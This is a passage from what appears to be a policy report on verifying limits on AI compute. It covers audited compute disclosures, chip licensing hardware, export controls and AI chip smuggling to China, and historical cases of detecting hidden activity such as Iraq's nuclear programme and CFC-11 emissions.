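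**Audit.** An outside auditor checks the disclosure.

In Dean and Larsen's illustration, a company that is not slowing down uses 66% of its compute on capabilities. After slowing down, it uses 20% on capabilities and 51% to serve customers. The chips keep earning money, so the proposal is easier for a company to accept than switching them off.

Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that nearly every plan for slowing AI needs a way to check how companies use their compute, because a company could otherwise break the rules using compute that nobody was monitoring. He also thinks that delaying large training runs is not enough, because researchers would keep finding better algorithms during the delay and progress could jump once the regulator approved the next run. Limiting research compute would slow algorithmic progress too.

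The published sample of 30 projects is a modest but useful check. The company draws it in proportion to compute, so large projects are more likely to appear. If capabilities work makes up 10% of the compute in the sampled category, the chance that at least one such project appears is 1 − 0.9^30, or 96%. If it makes up 2%, the chance falls to 45%. Even if such a project appears, readers would have to recognise it from the company's description.

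Classification is probably the weakest part of the scheme. Dean and Larsen admit that they cannot define capabilities research precisely, and two honest reviewers might disagree about how to classify a project that makes a model both safer and more useful. They worry most about misclassified research and work done on compute outside the company, because both can distort the figures without anyone lying. They therefore want companies to state explicitly that they are doing neither, and they want the disclosures to carry legal liability, for example as part of a company's financial reports.

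Dean and Larsen judge the basic version "not sufficiently robust" to verify a slowdown, since a real slowdown would give companies strong reasons to cheat. They think additional auditing measures could keep the error at about 6% even under that pressure. No company has tried the scheme, so the 6% is a forecast. In a blog post of the same title, Larsen and Dean (2026) write that they published quickly because of the urgency and are not very confident in any given detail.

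### What a 6% error would allow

Suppose a company has one million H100-equivalents and the auditor can account for all but 6% of their time. The unexplained part equals 60,000 chips. In thirty days at 40% of full speed, they could perform:

60,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 2.6 million seconds ≈ 6 × 10^25 FLOP

That is six times the level at which Miotti and Aguirre would require a licence, and more than sixty times the level at which Scher and colleagues would ban a run. The next table shows how much of the same company's compute a single thirty-day run would need to reach each limit.

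| Limit on one run | Share of the company's compute for 30 days |
|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 0.1% |
| 10^25 FLOP | 1% |
| 10^26 FLOP | 10% |
| 10^27 FLOP | 96% |

An audit with a 6% error could therefore rule out a secret run of 10^26 FLOP within a month, but not one of 10^25. To rule out the smaller run, the auditor would have to account for about 99% of the chips' time. A fixed percentage error also leaves room for larger secret runs as companies add chips. With 16,000 chips, 6% of their time is just enough for a run of 10^24 FLOP in a month, and with 160,000 it is just enough for 10^25.

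The same error matters less when the aim is to slow research. Larsen and Dean discuss a 15% cap on capabilities research, which they roughly estimate would delay an "intelligence explosion", a period of very fast AI-driven progress, by a year. If a company exceeded the cap by the full 6% of its compute, the true share would be 21%, which is two-fifths more than the rule allows but still far below 66%.

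The calculation also assumes the worst case, in which all the unexplained time belongs to one project. Real accounting errors would mostly be thousands of small mistakes scattered over many jobs, and nobody can train a large model on scattered minutes. A regulator could therefore set a second standard, under which a company may leave up to 6% of its total time unexplained, but not the time of any block of more than, say, 1,000 connected H100s. A block of 1,000 would need about 290 days to reach 10^25 FLOP on its own. A licensing regime would still need Shavit's training records for the large runs, because a regulator can learn little about any one run from a company's total.

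Baker and colleagues similarly consider sensors and taps outside the chips suitable mainly where a small amount of undeclared computing is acceptable. That probably means the early years of an agreement, before better algorithms make small amounts dangerous.

Unexplained hours don't prove cheating, so a regulator needs a plan for handling them. Baker and colleagues suggest first asking for clarification, then investigating the part of the site where the hours occurred, then demanding closer monitoring or a temporary halt. The regulator could also follow the American sulphur rule and count unexplained hours against the company's quota as if the chips had been training at full speed.

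### Chips that need a licence to run

Inspections and audits discover a violation after it has begun. Some researchers would rather build chips that stop working without a current permit, an idea usually called offline licensing. It could work as follows:

1. The chip produces a random number, which the owner sends to the licensing authority with the chip's identity.
2. The authority checks that the owner has quota left. It then signs a message containing the random number, an expiry date and an amount of computation, using a secret key.
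3. The chip checks the signature with a matching public key that the factory built into it, and runs until the date passes or the allowance is used up.

The random number prevents the owner from reusing an old permit. The chip needs no internet connection, because someone can carry the message to it on a memory stick.

If each H100 receives an allowance of 10^21 operations, a chip running at 40% of full speed uses it up in 29 days. In that time, 10,000 such chips could complete a run of 10^25 FLOP. Such allowances suit a quota on total use. To limit single runs, each chip must also record which other chips it is working with.

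A permit's expiry date determines how much computing an owner can do after the authority refuses a renewal. A thousand H100s with three months left could still perform about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, three times the threshold above which Scher and colleagues would ban training runs. With one week left, they could perform about 2 × 10^23 FLOP. Shorter permits are safer, but a breakdown at the authority would stop compliant data centres sooner.

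*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes a more ambitious design. All data entering or leaving the AI chip passes through a second processor, which can read the data and enforce rules about it. A sealed case protects both the chip and the processor. Tampering with the case erases the secret keys and can also destroy the chip. The second processor would need new firmware about every three months, and would block the chip until the owner installed it.

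Petrie and colleagues leave open who would hold the keys, with options ranging from the chip's owner to a group of governments. A key held by the owner could help prove claims to others but would not restrain the owner. The manufacturer could hold the key most easily, since it already signs its chips' firmware. But most manufacturers of leading chips are American, and other countries would fear that the US government could order them to stop signing.

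Several governments could share the power to issue permits. If any three of five key-holders can issue a permit, a thief would have to steal three keys to forge one, and blocking a permit would take three governments acting together. If all five must sign, forgery is harder, but any one government can shut down everyone's chips by refusing. Baker and colleagues mention a milder arrangement, in which the owner issues its own permits on a few designated chips while inspectors watch but cannot refuse them. This would reveal what is running without letting a rival shut the chips down.

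**Forgery and abuse.** A stolen signing key could unlock every chip that accepts it, and a government that controlled the keys could use them to cripple a rival's economy in a dispute unrelated to AI. Petrie and colleagues discuss rules that would permanently guarantee that chips can do certain kinds of work, which would limit the damage. They also propose separating the circuit that detects tampering from everything else, so that no one can trigger it remotely.

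The record of hardware security is not encouraging. In 2021 Nvidia began selling gaming chips designed to slow down when mining cryptocurrency. It accidentally released software that removed the limit from one model, and by 2022 miners had programs that bypassed it on others. Baker and colleagues report that Intel counted 55 weaknesses found in 2024 in its own and AMD's technologies of this type. A manufacturer can sometimes repair a flaw in the firmware, but seldom one in the silicon. Baker and colleagues, like Ansari, therefore put much of their hope in devices that make tampering visible to an inspector. With such devices, a licence on the chip would supplement inspections.

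Nobody can add a sealed security circuit to a chip after it leaves the factory. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. At the same price, replacing all 20 million frontier chips would cost about $600 billion. A regulator could instead put sensors or locked cases around these chips, or monitor them more closely until they wear out.

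**Readiness.** The circuits would be small. One design that Ansari describes would spread 10,000 security blocks over an H100 and use less than 1% of its area. The H100 also has counters that track its operations, but Nvidia built them to find faults, and they offer little protection against a dishonest owner. Ansari cites an estimate that chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop secure metering, and four more years to get it into enough data centres. If the companies started now, licensing could cover most computing between 2032 and 2034. Al Ramiah and colleagues, who want such chips as part of a global "pause button", also accept that the hardware is not ready.

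### Trade secrets

AI companies have good reason to fear inspections. A finished model may have cost billions of dollars, and a thief could carry it away on a few disks. Under an agreement between the United States and China, each side would also suspect the other's inspectors of spying or planting devices to sabotage the data centre.

In Shavit's proposal, inspectors never need to see the model. The developer first gives them only hashes of its records. These reveal nothing useful, but they prevent the developer from changing the records later without detection. The records themselves go to a "trusted cluster", a small group of computers with no outside connection. The re-running happens there, and the inspector learns only whether the records passed.

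The inspectors and the company both have to trust this cluster. In the version by Baker and colleagues, the inspectors supply and run the computers, so they know that the results are genuine. The company guards the room and controls what leaves it, so it knows that no one has taken the model. The company could also examine the sensors and taps before installation and take a random sample of them apart.

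A cheaper option is confidential computing, a feature of some recent chips that keeps data encrypted while it is processed by a program both sides have approved. The UK AI Security Institute has tried it in a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software. Petrie and colleagues noted in 2025 that the versions for AI chips did not yet support work spread across many chips, which large models need. Baker and colleagues expect that a determined attacker could break current versions.

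Secrecy also makes the inspector's job harder. Letting the company read the tests beforehand would allow it to prepare for them, but otherwise it has to trust that they collect no more information than they should. An inspector who sees only a "pass" has no details to follow up when something looks odd. Human investigators who could ask new questions would catch more, but each answer would reveal a little more about the company. Baker and colleagues suggest that AI systems might eventually do this work, since their operators could afterwards erase what the systems had learned.

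Ordinary checks on total use need much less information, so a regulator could keep the trusted cluster for large training runs.

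## Preventing relocation through smuggled chips, foreign sites and rented compute

Inspectors can check a data centre only where they have a right to enter, and a quota adopted by one country gives them no such right in another. A company that wants more compute than its quota allows can look across the border in three ways:

- Smuggling: somebody secretly ships chips to a place where they may not go.
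- Moving the activity: the company builds or buys a data centre in a country without a quota, and trains its models there.
- Renting: the company stays at home and uses a foreign data centre over the internet.

Customs officers can try to intercept smuggled chips, but they have no power over a foreign data centre that obeys local law. When a company rents compute abroad, customs officers have no chips to intercept, because only data crosses the border.

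Most of the evidence on chips comes from US export controls, which are meant to keep compute out of China. A domestic quota would instead have to stop companies from moving their training elsewhere. Either way, the regulator needs to know where the chips are and who is using them.

### Chinese clothing in Africa

For decades the United States limited clothing imports from China and other countries through quotas under the Multifibre Arrangement. In 2000 Congress passed the African Growth and Opportunity Act, which let eligible African countries sell clothing to Americans free of both quotas and tariffs. Such trade agreements usually contain rules of origin, which require enough of the work or material to come from the favoured country. Congress waived that requirement for the poorer African countries, so factories there only had to assemble the garments and could use cloth from anywhere.

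Rotunno, Vézina and Wang (2013), in *The rise and fall of (Chinese) African apparel exports*, tested whether Chinese companies used Africa to get round their quotas. For each type of garment, they compared what China shipped to an African country with what that country shipped to the United States between 1996 and 2008. If African factories were only finishing Chinese clothes, the two flows should have risen together only for garments whose Chinese quota was nearly full, and only in countries without a rule of origin.

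The data fitted that pattern. Where both conditions held, a 10% increase in clothing imports from China was associated with a roughly 0.8% increase in clothing exports to the United States. This average is small, and most combinations of country and garment in the data recorded no trade at all. The researchers found no significant link in Mauritius and South Africa, which had to follow rules of origin, or when they replaced China with other large clothing exporters. Africa also imported too little Chinese cloth to account for the clothes it exported, which suggests that much of the clothing arrived nearly finished.

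Rotunno and colleagues estimate that the combination of quotas and missing rules of origin accounted for as much as 64% of Botswana's clothing exports to the United States, 45% of Kenya's, 35% of Madagascar's and 23% of Lesotho's. They call these figures back-of-the-envelope calculations, and in the published abstract they say only that quota-hopping explains the African boom "in part".

The main US clothing quotas ended in 2005. Chinese exports to the United States surged, African exports fell, and many of the Asian-owned factories left, even though the US government kept temporary limits on some Chinese clothing until the end of 2008.

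Most of this trade was probably legal. American inspectors visited factories in seven African countries in 2002, including a quarter of those in Botswana and Swaziland, but they could act only against false certificates, and opening an assembly plant was legal. The European Union also gave African clothing favourable access, but it kept its rules of origin, and its imports from the same countries did not boom. This is the best evidence that the wording of the rule mattered more than the number of inspectors.

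The United States has never closed the third-country gap in AGOA, its trade scheme for African exporters. African Business' *Does AGOA's third country rule damage African textile production?* (2026) reports that these exporters may still use Chinese and Indian textiles, and credits the scheme with hundreds of thousands of jobs. A country that hosts foreign data centres would likewise cite jobs to defend its exemption from a compute quota.

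### Bitcoin mining after China's ban

Bitcoin miners earn new bitcoin by running specialised machines that compete to solve numerical puzzles. The machines need only cheap electricity and an internet connection, so they are easy to move. In May 2021 China's government announced a crackdown on mining, and over the next few weeks provincial authorities closed the largest sites. In September the national government declared all cryptocurrency transactions illegal.

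The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, a research centre at the University of Cambridge, estimated each country's share of the network's computing from the internet addresses of miners:

| Month | China | United States | Kazakhstan |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2019 | 76% | 4% | 1% |
| April 2021 | 46% | 17% | 8% |
| August 2021 | 0% | 35% | 18% |
| January 2022 | 21% | 38% | 13% |

The network's total speed, which can be worked out from public records, roughly halved between May and July 2021 and had recovered by the end of the year. The ban therefore shut down many machines, but within about six months other machines, along with some of the same ones shipped abroad, had made up the lost speed.

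The zero for August was almost certainly wrong. The Cambridge researchers thought that many Chinese miners had carried on in secret and sent their traffic through foreign addresses. As the miners grew more confident they stopped doing this, and China reappeared in the data in September with a 22% share. All these shares are approximate, because the researchers saw less than half of the network and an internet address is easy to disguise. By these figures, mining in China at the start of 2022 was still about half of what it had been before the ban. This is discouraging, because China has one of the world's most powerful police states and controls its own electricity grid.

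Kazakhstan, which had cheap coal power and a border with China, received many of the machines. Its electricity demand grew by about 8% in 2021, several times the usual rate, and parts of the country had power cuts. The energy ministry estimated that unregistered miners were using about 1,200 megawatts, twice as much as registered miners. The grid operator cut off power to miners in January 2022, and by March the authorities had closed 106 sites, some of which they linked to politically connected owners.

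A Kazakh law in force since April 2023 requires cryptocurrency miners to hold a licence. They may buy power from the national grid only when it has a surplus, through a central auction and within a quota. Kazakhstan's share of world mining had already fallen before the law, and Cambridge's monthly map stops in January 2022, so it is hard to say how much the licences achieved. Illegal mining continued. In 2025 investigators in the east of the country reported that power company staff had diverted about $16.5 million worth of electricity to unlicensed miners over two years. Electricity records are a useful check on compute only if the people who keep them are honest.

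Training a frontier model is harder to move than cryptocurrency mining. A mining machine can run alone in a shed, while a large training run needs a specially built data centre and engineers to keep it running. A developer that wanted to leave would probably need a year or more to build a new site, but it could rent an existing one in an afternoon.

### How many AI chips reach China illegally

No one knows precisely how many advanced chips are smuggled into China. In a 2025 report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand were smuggled in during 2024. They based their middle estimate of 140,000 on press reports, court records and advertisements by Chinese sellers.

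If those 140,000 chips were as fast as H100s and all worked together, they could perform about 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP in thirty days. They are scattered among many buyers, but about a fifteenth of them in one place would be enough to reach a cap of 10^25 FLOP on a single run in that time.

Sales through intermediaries may add substantially to the total. The businesswoman Alice Huang is linked to more than $7 billion in Nvidia chip sales to China, according to a headline in The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule*. At $40,000 a chip, that would be about 175,000 chips over several years, though some of the money presumably paid for other equipment.

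### The American prosecutions

Morrison Foerster's *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem* describes three groups of prosecutions from 2025. In March 2026, prosecutors in New York brought a much larger case, charging a co-founder of the server manufacturer Super Micro and two other men, but not the company.

| Case | Amount | Alleged method | Charges and pleas |
|---|---|---|---|
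| ALX Solutions, August 2025 | About $1 million from one Chinese company, plus other payments | Shipments through freight companies in Singapore and Malaysia | Two people charged |
| Janford Realtor, November 2025 | Nearly $4 million in transfers from China | A Florida front company, with false contracts naming buyers in Malaysia and Thailand | Four people charged |
| Operation Gatekeeper, December 2025 | At least $160 million of chips, exported or stopped on the way | False buyers and new labels, with the chips declared as "adapters" | One guilty plea, two others charged |
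| Super Micro co-founder, March 2026 | $2.5 billion of servers sold to a company in South-East Asia, at least $510 million of them diverted to China within weeks | Repacking, false documents and dummy servers for auditors to inspect | Three people charged |

Apart from the guilty plea, these are accusations. If they are accurate, the early smugglers were not very careful. ALX Solutions was founded 20 days after the chips began to need a licence, and Janford Realtor, as its name suggests, was not in the chip industry. Both should have been easy for a seller to spot. The dummy servers are more worrying for anyone designing a compute quota, because an inspector who counted boxes and read the serial numbers on their labels would have found nothing wrong.

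The cases also cover a small part of the probable trade. If each chip cost $30,000, Operation Gatekeeper involved around 5,000 chips over about two years, which is less than 4% of Grunewald and Fist's middle estimate for 2024 alone.

Few officials are looking for smuggled chips. BIS, the Commerce Department bureau that enforces export controls for the whole American economy, has a staff of about 600. In 2025 it had only one export control officer for South-East Asia and Australasia, the region through which most of the suspected smuggling ran. Congress raised the bureau's 2026 budget by 23%, including several million dollars for enforcing the controls on semiconductors. More staff may not be enough if their superiors are reluctant to act. In CBS News' *Inside Lutnick's Commerce Department, lack of action on alleged AI chip smuggling* (2026), former officials allege that the department failed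 to follow up evidence of smuggling.

### Megaspeed and the Senate hearing

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in May 2025 that there was no evidence of AI chips being diverted. But on 3 December 2026 he told the Senate Banking Committee that "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it", according to Mollman's *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (2026). NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) reports that he had never acknowledged this before. He maintained that Nvidia itself had complied with the law.

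Much of the questioning concerned Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (McGuire, 2026) describes how it acquired so many chips. In October 2023 the United States banned sales of advanced AI chips to companies headquartered in China, wherever they operated. Three weeks later a newly created Singaporean company took over Megaspeed from a holding company owned by Alice Huang, who is not described as a relative of Nvidia's chief executive. Four days after that, Megaspeed became a certified Nvidia cloud provider. It had no customers and no experience of running data centres, and it ended the year with $5.7 million in cash. It then won a large commitment from the Chinese company Alibaba, borrowed billions of dollars and bought billions of dollars' worth of chips. The purchases needed no licence because the buyer was, on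 paper, Singaporean.

Nvidia reportedly put Megaspeed on an internal "do not sell" list in June 2025, but Megaspeed kept receiving chips from Nvidia's other customers. One possible source was Aivres, the American affiliate of Inspur, a Chinese server manufacturer under US sanctions. US export rules do not cover sales to Chinese-owned companies inside the United States.

Huang wrote in *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026) that he had not believed Megaspeed was diverting chips and that "no company alone can stop smuggling". Nvidia has created the posts of chief compliance officer and vice president of global intelligence, and has developed a tool called Fleet Intelligence to help detect smuggled chips. McGuire notes that Huang would not or could not tell the senators how many chips had gone to Megaspeed, which McGuire considers the most important question of the hearing.

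In *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026), Senator Tim Scott, who chaired the hearing, spoke of smuggling, "third country intermediaries, and remote access workarounds". Megaspeed is suspected of combining all three, and a regulator that dealt with each separately might have missed it.

### Why renting was legal

US export law developed around shipped goods. In 2009 BIS advised that renting out computing power is not an export, and it confirmed this in 2014 (Wiley, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, 2026). A Chinese developer that could not buy advanced chips could therefore legally rent 10,000 of them in Malaysia.

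The Bureau of Industry and Security closed most of this gap with a rule in force since 19 November 2026. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre if the exporter knows that the data centre will supply a "significant" volume of compute to a company headquartered in China or another country under a US arms embargo, or to such a company's subsidiaries. Officials decide each application case by case. This is in effect a rule of origin for compute, since it depends on the nationality of the user's parent company rather than the location of the data centre.

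Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million TPP, or about 760 H100s. Running at 40% of full speed, these chips would take 38 days to reach 10^24 FLOP and just over a year to reach 10^25. The threshold is close to the 1,000 H100-equivalents at which Aguirre would require a licence for hardware.

The rule has several features that a compute quota could borrow:

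- BIS adds up the compute at "linked" data centres, meaning sites networked to work as a unified whole.
- A data centre that starts serving Chinese customers after it receives the chips needs a licence at that point, even if it bought them second-hand.
- Data centres already serving such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence.
- Data centres, chip exporters and foreign chip factories must find out who directly or indirectly owns their customers.

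BIS now requires a licence to export advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where it considers the risk of diversion high. Sales to American-owned companies there are exempt if the exporter reports them. Countries that tolerate evasion may face import restrictions or tighter chip controls.

The rule still has gaps. A customer could rent 700 H100s from each of several unconnected companies, though it would struggle to use them for one training run without linking them. The rule also exempts "commercial recommender systems", the software that chooses videos or products for users. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, runs some of the world's largest recommender systems and also trains frontier language models. Both kinds of work can use the same chips, so someone will have to check what the chips are used for. The rule also depends on what the exporter knows. US export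 law treats awareness that something is highly probable as knowledge, so deliberate blindness is no defence, but proving it requires investigators.

The rule applies to chips that leave the United States or change hands abroad, so a Chinese company that rents from a data centre in Texas seems to fall outside it. A bill, the Remote Access Security Act, would explicitly extend export controls to remote access. The House of Representatives passed it 369 to 22 in January 2026.

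Companies began to react before the rule took effect. *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) reports that Nvidia had imposed a 51% non-Chinese quota on its cloud partners, and that the black-market price of a rack of its B300 chips had climbed to $2.8 million. The higher price suggests that supply is tightening, though growing demand would also raise it. After BIS issued the rule, Nvidia warned its customers that they could face lawsuits for serving Chinese clients, according to *Nvidia warns customers of new US rule* (Morales, 2026).

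### Customer checks by cloud providers

Banks must establish who their customers are, a duty usually called "know your customer". Several governments and researchers would like cloud companies to do the same. The companies would verify each customer's identity and ultimate owner, ask what the compute is for, and report large or suspicious rentals.

Such checks work well against a restricted company that rents under its own name or through an obvious subsidiary, but much less well against a well-prepared intermediary. Megaspeed would have passed a simple identity check because it was registered in Singapore. A provider would have had to ask why a company with $5.7 million in cash needed billions of dollars' worth of chips, and who would use them.

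*A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026) examines the problem of customers who spread their work over many small rentals. Experts consulted for the paper at the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, reasoned that if a customer can divide a job among ten clusters, the threshold for checks must be about a tenth of the size of the job the regulator wants to catch. Under the November rule, checks would then start at about 76 H100s, which would cover many universities and start-ups. Providers would also have to compare payment details and usage patterns across accounts to recognise ten small rentals as one project, and most of the customers they monitored would have done nothing wrong.

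Other members of the group replied that a frontier training run is orders of magnitude larger than ordinary research, so a regulator can set a threshold well below frontier scale without covering ordinary research. This is probably right for a cap of 10^25 FLOP, but it is wrong for a limit as low as the 10^22 FLOP that Scher and colleagues would monitor.

The law requires customer checks only in some cases. In January 2024 the Biden administration proposed requiring American cloud companies to verify all foreign customers and report those who train large models, but it left office without finishing the rule. The licences for H200 sales to China require buyers to screen remote users, and the November rule requires data centres that hold controlled chips abroad to carry out ownership checks. Providers inside the United States have no comparable general duty.

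### Checking where a chip is

A location check uses the fact that no signal travels faster than light. The chip holds a secret key that nobody can read. A server at a known place, called a landmark, sends it a random number, and the chip signs the number with its key and returns it. The landmark measures how long this takes:

greatest possible distance = signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

Light in an optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres in a millisecond. If a chip's reply reaches a landmark server in Singapore within 4 milliseconds of the server's request, the chip can be no more than about 400 kilometres away. From Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, the round trip would take at least 26 milliseconds. The owner can make the chip appear further away by delaying the reply, but cannot make it appear closer without extracting the chip's key. Real networks are slower than this calculation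 assumes, so a chip that has not been moved may need to be checked against several landmarks to prove that it is where it should be.

Tang and Tran report that early versions of location checks are accurate to a few hundred miles. That is enough to distinguish Malaysia from mainland China, but too coarse near a border. They regard the checks mainly as a way of deciding where to send investigators, with priority given to chips that report from the wrong country or stop responding. This would help an agency with one officer for a whole region, and it would have exposed the dummy servers, which had no working chip to sign a reply. It would not detect evasion through renting, because a rented chip stays where its owner said it would be.

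Nvidia has developed software that shows which country a chip is in. As of February 2026, it worked only on Blackwell chips, and Nvidia stressed that the software could not switch a chip off. American law does not yet require location checks, but the Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in May 2025, would make them compulsory for exported AI chips.

| Control | What it can catch | What it misses | Status in US law |
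|---|---|---|---|
| Export licence | Open sales to restricted buyers or countries | False buyers, resale, sales to Chinese firms inside the US | In force |
| Remote-access rule | Large rentals from data centres abroad | Rentals below the threshold, data centres inside the US | In force since November 2026 |
| Customer checks | Restricted companies and poorly disguised intermediaries | Well-prepared intermediaries, small rentals at several providers | Required only for some data centres and licences |
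| Location checks | Chips that have moved or gone silent | Rented chips, older chips without the software | Voluntary |

### Which controls do the most

The regulator's greatest advantage is that chips come from a small number of suppliers, so it could register them as they leave the factory. Kazakhstan, by contrast, had to find thousands of mining machines after they had arrived, and the Americans who inspected African factories came after the trade was established. The register would at first omit chips already sold, but companies replace their hardware every few years, so a register begun now would cover most useful compute before long.

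Tracking is only as reliable as the least reliable owner in a chip's history. According to McGuire, Huang told the senators that he could not be held accountable for the companies to which his customers sold chips. That is a fairly strong defence under the present rules, because liability depends on what a seller knows, and sellers can avoid learning much by not asking questions. McGuire concludes that the government cannot leave enforcement to private companies.

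One remedy would be to make every registered holder responsible for its chips until another registered holder accepts them. A server manufacturer that sold to a company like Megaspeed would remain responsible if the buyer could not show the chips to an inspector. Sellers would soon demand accounts, site plans and electricity contracts they had not previously asked to see. A real drawback is that honest newcomers would find it harder to buy chips. A register open to inspection would also have to protect commercial secrets.

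Seller liability is limited, though, when a host country does not cooperate, because a manufacturer in Taiwan or California cannot inspect a warehouse in Johor, Malaysia. Since July 2025 Malaysia has required 30 days' notice before anyone re-exports American AI chips, and in February 2025 Singapore charged three men with fraud over servers worth about $390 million. Both governments acted under heavy American pressure, but they have search powers on their own territory that BIS lacks.

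The clothing and mining cases suggest that common rules matter even more than local policing. A single country outside the system can take in much of the activity that others forbid, as Kazakhstan did within a few months, and it has good reason to do so as long as it wants the investment and has enough electricity. Members of a compute agreement would therefore need to apply the same limit, count compute by the nationality of the user's ultimate parent company as well as by location, and refuse to sell chips to countries that do not join. Only the refusal to sell chips gives outsiders a strong reason to join, and it works only while members control the chip supply.

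### Whether strict limits create new suppliers

The usual objection is that strict limits eventually destroy this control, because buyers who cannot get American chips will buy Chinese ones, and Chinese manufacturers will use the money to improve until the regulator has nothing left to withhold. In his statement to the Senate, Huang made a version of this argument his first principle, saying that the United States is best served when the world builds its AI on American technology. He has a commercial interest in selling chips, but that does not determine whether the argument is sound.

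Tang and Tran warn that each further layer of monitoring gives a country more reason to rely on its own chips, and that restricting one way of getting compute shifts demand to others. For example, tighter rules on renting may increase smuggling, while legal sales of H200s may reduce the demand for renting.

But they also found that selling H200s to China did not appear to change the government's push for self-sufficiency. Beijing approved foreign chips selectively and reportedly required some buyers to take Chinese chips as well, in a 70 to 30 ratio. If China intends to replace American chips whether or not it can buy them, allowing sales delays the switch only slightly and supplies a great deal of compute in the meantime. The researchers they cite estimated that the H200 policy would let China buy just under a million chips, more than twice as many comparable chips as its own factories would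 make in 2026.

Congress is trying to slow the alternative suppliers directly. McGuire expects it to pass the MATCH Act by the end of the year. Among other things, the act would ban sales to China of all ASML's immersion lithography machines, the most sophisticated chipmaking tools that China can still import. A second bill, the AI Overwatch Act, would keep Nvidia's Blackwell chips out of China for at least 18 months.

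The objection matters less if the United States wants only to stay ahead, because it can tolerate a Chinese industry that makes fewer and slower chips. It matters far more for a worldwide cap on training runs. Even 400,000 chips as fast as an H100, made outside the agreement in one year, could together perform about 4 × 10^26 FLOP a month, forty times the level at which Miotti and Aguirre would require a licence. Customs work and customer checks in Singapore would not affect these chips. China has to be a member for such a cap to work, with inspectors counting chips at its factories as they do at TSMC's.

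## Finding undeclared data centres

Even if China joined an agreement and inspectors accounted for every chip-hour at every registered data centre, a government could still train a forbidden model in an unregistered building. The IAEA, which inspects nuclear sites, had this problem in Iraq. Its inspectors correctly reported that no declared reactor fuel was missing, while thousands of Iraqis were working on a bomb.

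### Iraq before 1991

Iraq belonged to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which required it to declare its nuclear material and let the IAEA check it. Inspectors visited the Tuwaitha research centre near Baghdad about twice a year and counted the fuel. They entered only the buildings where Iraq had declared material, but other buildings on the site housed part of a secret nuclear programme. At Tarmiya, north of Baghdad, Iraq was installing large electromagnetic machines to enrich uranium. The United States had abandoned this method after the Second World War, and few people were looking for it.

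Foreign intelligence agencies also missed most of the programme. When the Gulf War air campaign began in January 1991, the American target list included two nuclear sites. After the war, inspectors found more than twenty. Iraq had buried the power cables to Tarmiya, so the plant did not look like a heavy user of electricity.

Inspectors found these sites because Iraq had lost the war and the UN Security Council could demand access to anywhere in the country. They also had help from an Iraqi engineer who had defected and described the enrichment machines. In June 1991 they photographed trucks carrying parts of the machines away from a military base, while Iraqi soldiers fired over their heads. Iraq admitted the enrichment work the following month. It kept other parts of the programme secret until 1995, when Saddam Hussein's son-in-law Hussein Kamel, who had run the weapons programmes, fled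 to Jordan. Iraq then handed over a large store of hidden documents.

### The 1997 Additional Protocol

The IAEA already had the right to request a "special inspection" of an undeclared place, but it had never used this right in Iraq, partly because it rarely knew where to look. In 1997 its board approved the Additional Protocol, a supplementary agreement that countries may choose to join. A country that joins must:

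- describe its whole nuclear industry, including uranium mines, research that uses no nuclear material, and factories that make parts for enrichment machines;
- report its exports of specialised nuclear equipment;
- admit inspectors to other places at short notice, usually 24 hours, or two hours for a building on a site they are already visiting;
- let inspectors wipe surfaces for dust and analyse it.

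Dust samples have been particularly useful to nuclear inspectors. In 2003 Iran let inspectors into a workshop in Tehran only after renovating it, but their samples still contained particles of highly enriched uranium. Iran later admitted that it had tested enrichment machines there.

The protocol's main weakness is that joining is voluntary. More than 140 countries apply it, but Iran did so only from 2003 to 2006 and from 2016 to 2021. Inspectors still need a reason to visit a particular building. An exile group publicly revealed Iran's large enrichment plant at Natanz in 2002.

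A compute agreement could copy most of these powers. Members would declare chip factories, stored chips and unfinished data centres as well as working ones, and would admit inspectors to other buildings at a day's notice. An operator could not discreetly empty a site of 10,000 H100s in a day, since they fill some 1,250 servers weighing about 160 tonnes. The operator would have time to wipe the disks, though, so an inspection could reveal a hidden data centre but not what it had trained.

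### A banned gas in the air

Scientists detected another hidden violation without any right of access. CFC-11, a gas used mainly to make insulating foam, damages the ozone layer, and the Montreal Protocol required all countries to stop producing it by 2010. Governments had reported production close to zero since 2006. Old foam leaks the gas for decades, but as the amount left in the foam shrank, the concentration in the air should have fallen faster and faster.

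Montzka, Dutton and colleagues (2018), in *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11*, found that the concentration of CFC-11 fell steadily from 2002 to 2012, and that the decline then slowed by about half. They calculated that emissions had risen by about a quarter, from about 54,000 tonnes a year to 67,000.

The measurements also gave a rough location. The difference in concentration between the northern and southern hemispheres grew by 50%, which pointed to a source in the north. After 2012, autumn air that was rich in CFC-11 at the Mauna Loa Observatory in Hawaii also began to contain high levels of other industrial gases from eastern Asia.

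Montzka and colleagues considered several innocent explanations for the apparent rise in CFC-11 emissions. Demolishing buildings releases the gas, but that should have raised emissions first in rich countries, and American emissions had fallen. Old foam could explain the rise only if the share of the gas leaking out each year had doubled in fifteen years. Changes in the upper atmosphere might account for up to half of the rise, but no simulation with constant emissions reproduced the growing difference in CFC-11 between the hemispheres. They concluded that someone was probably making CFC-11 and not reporting it.

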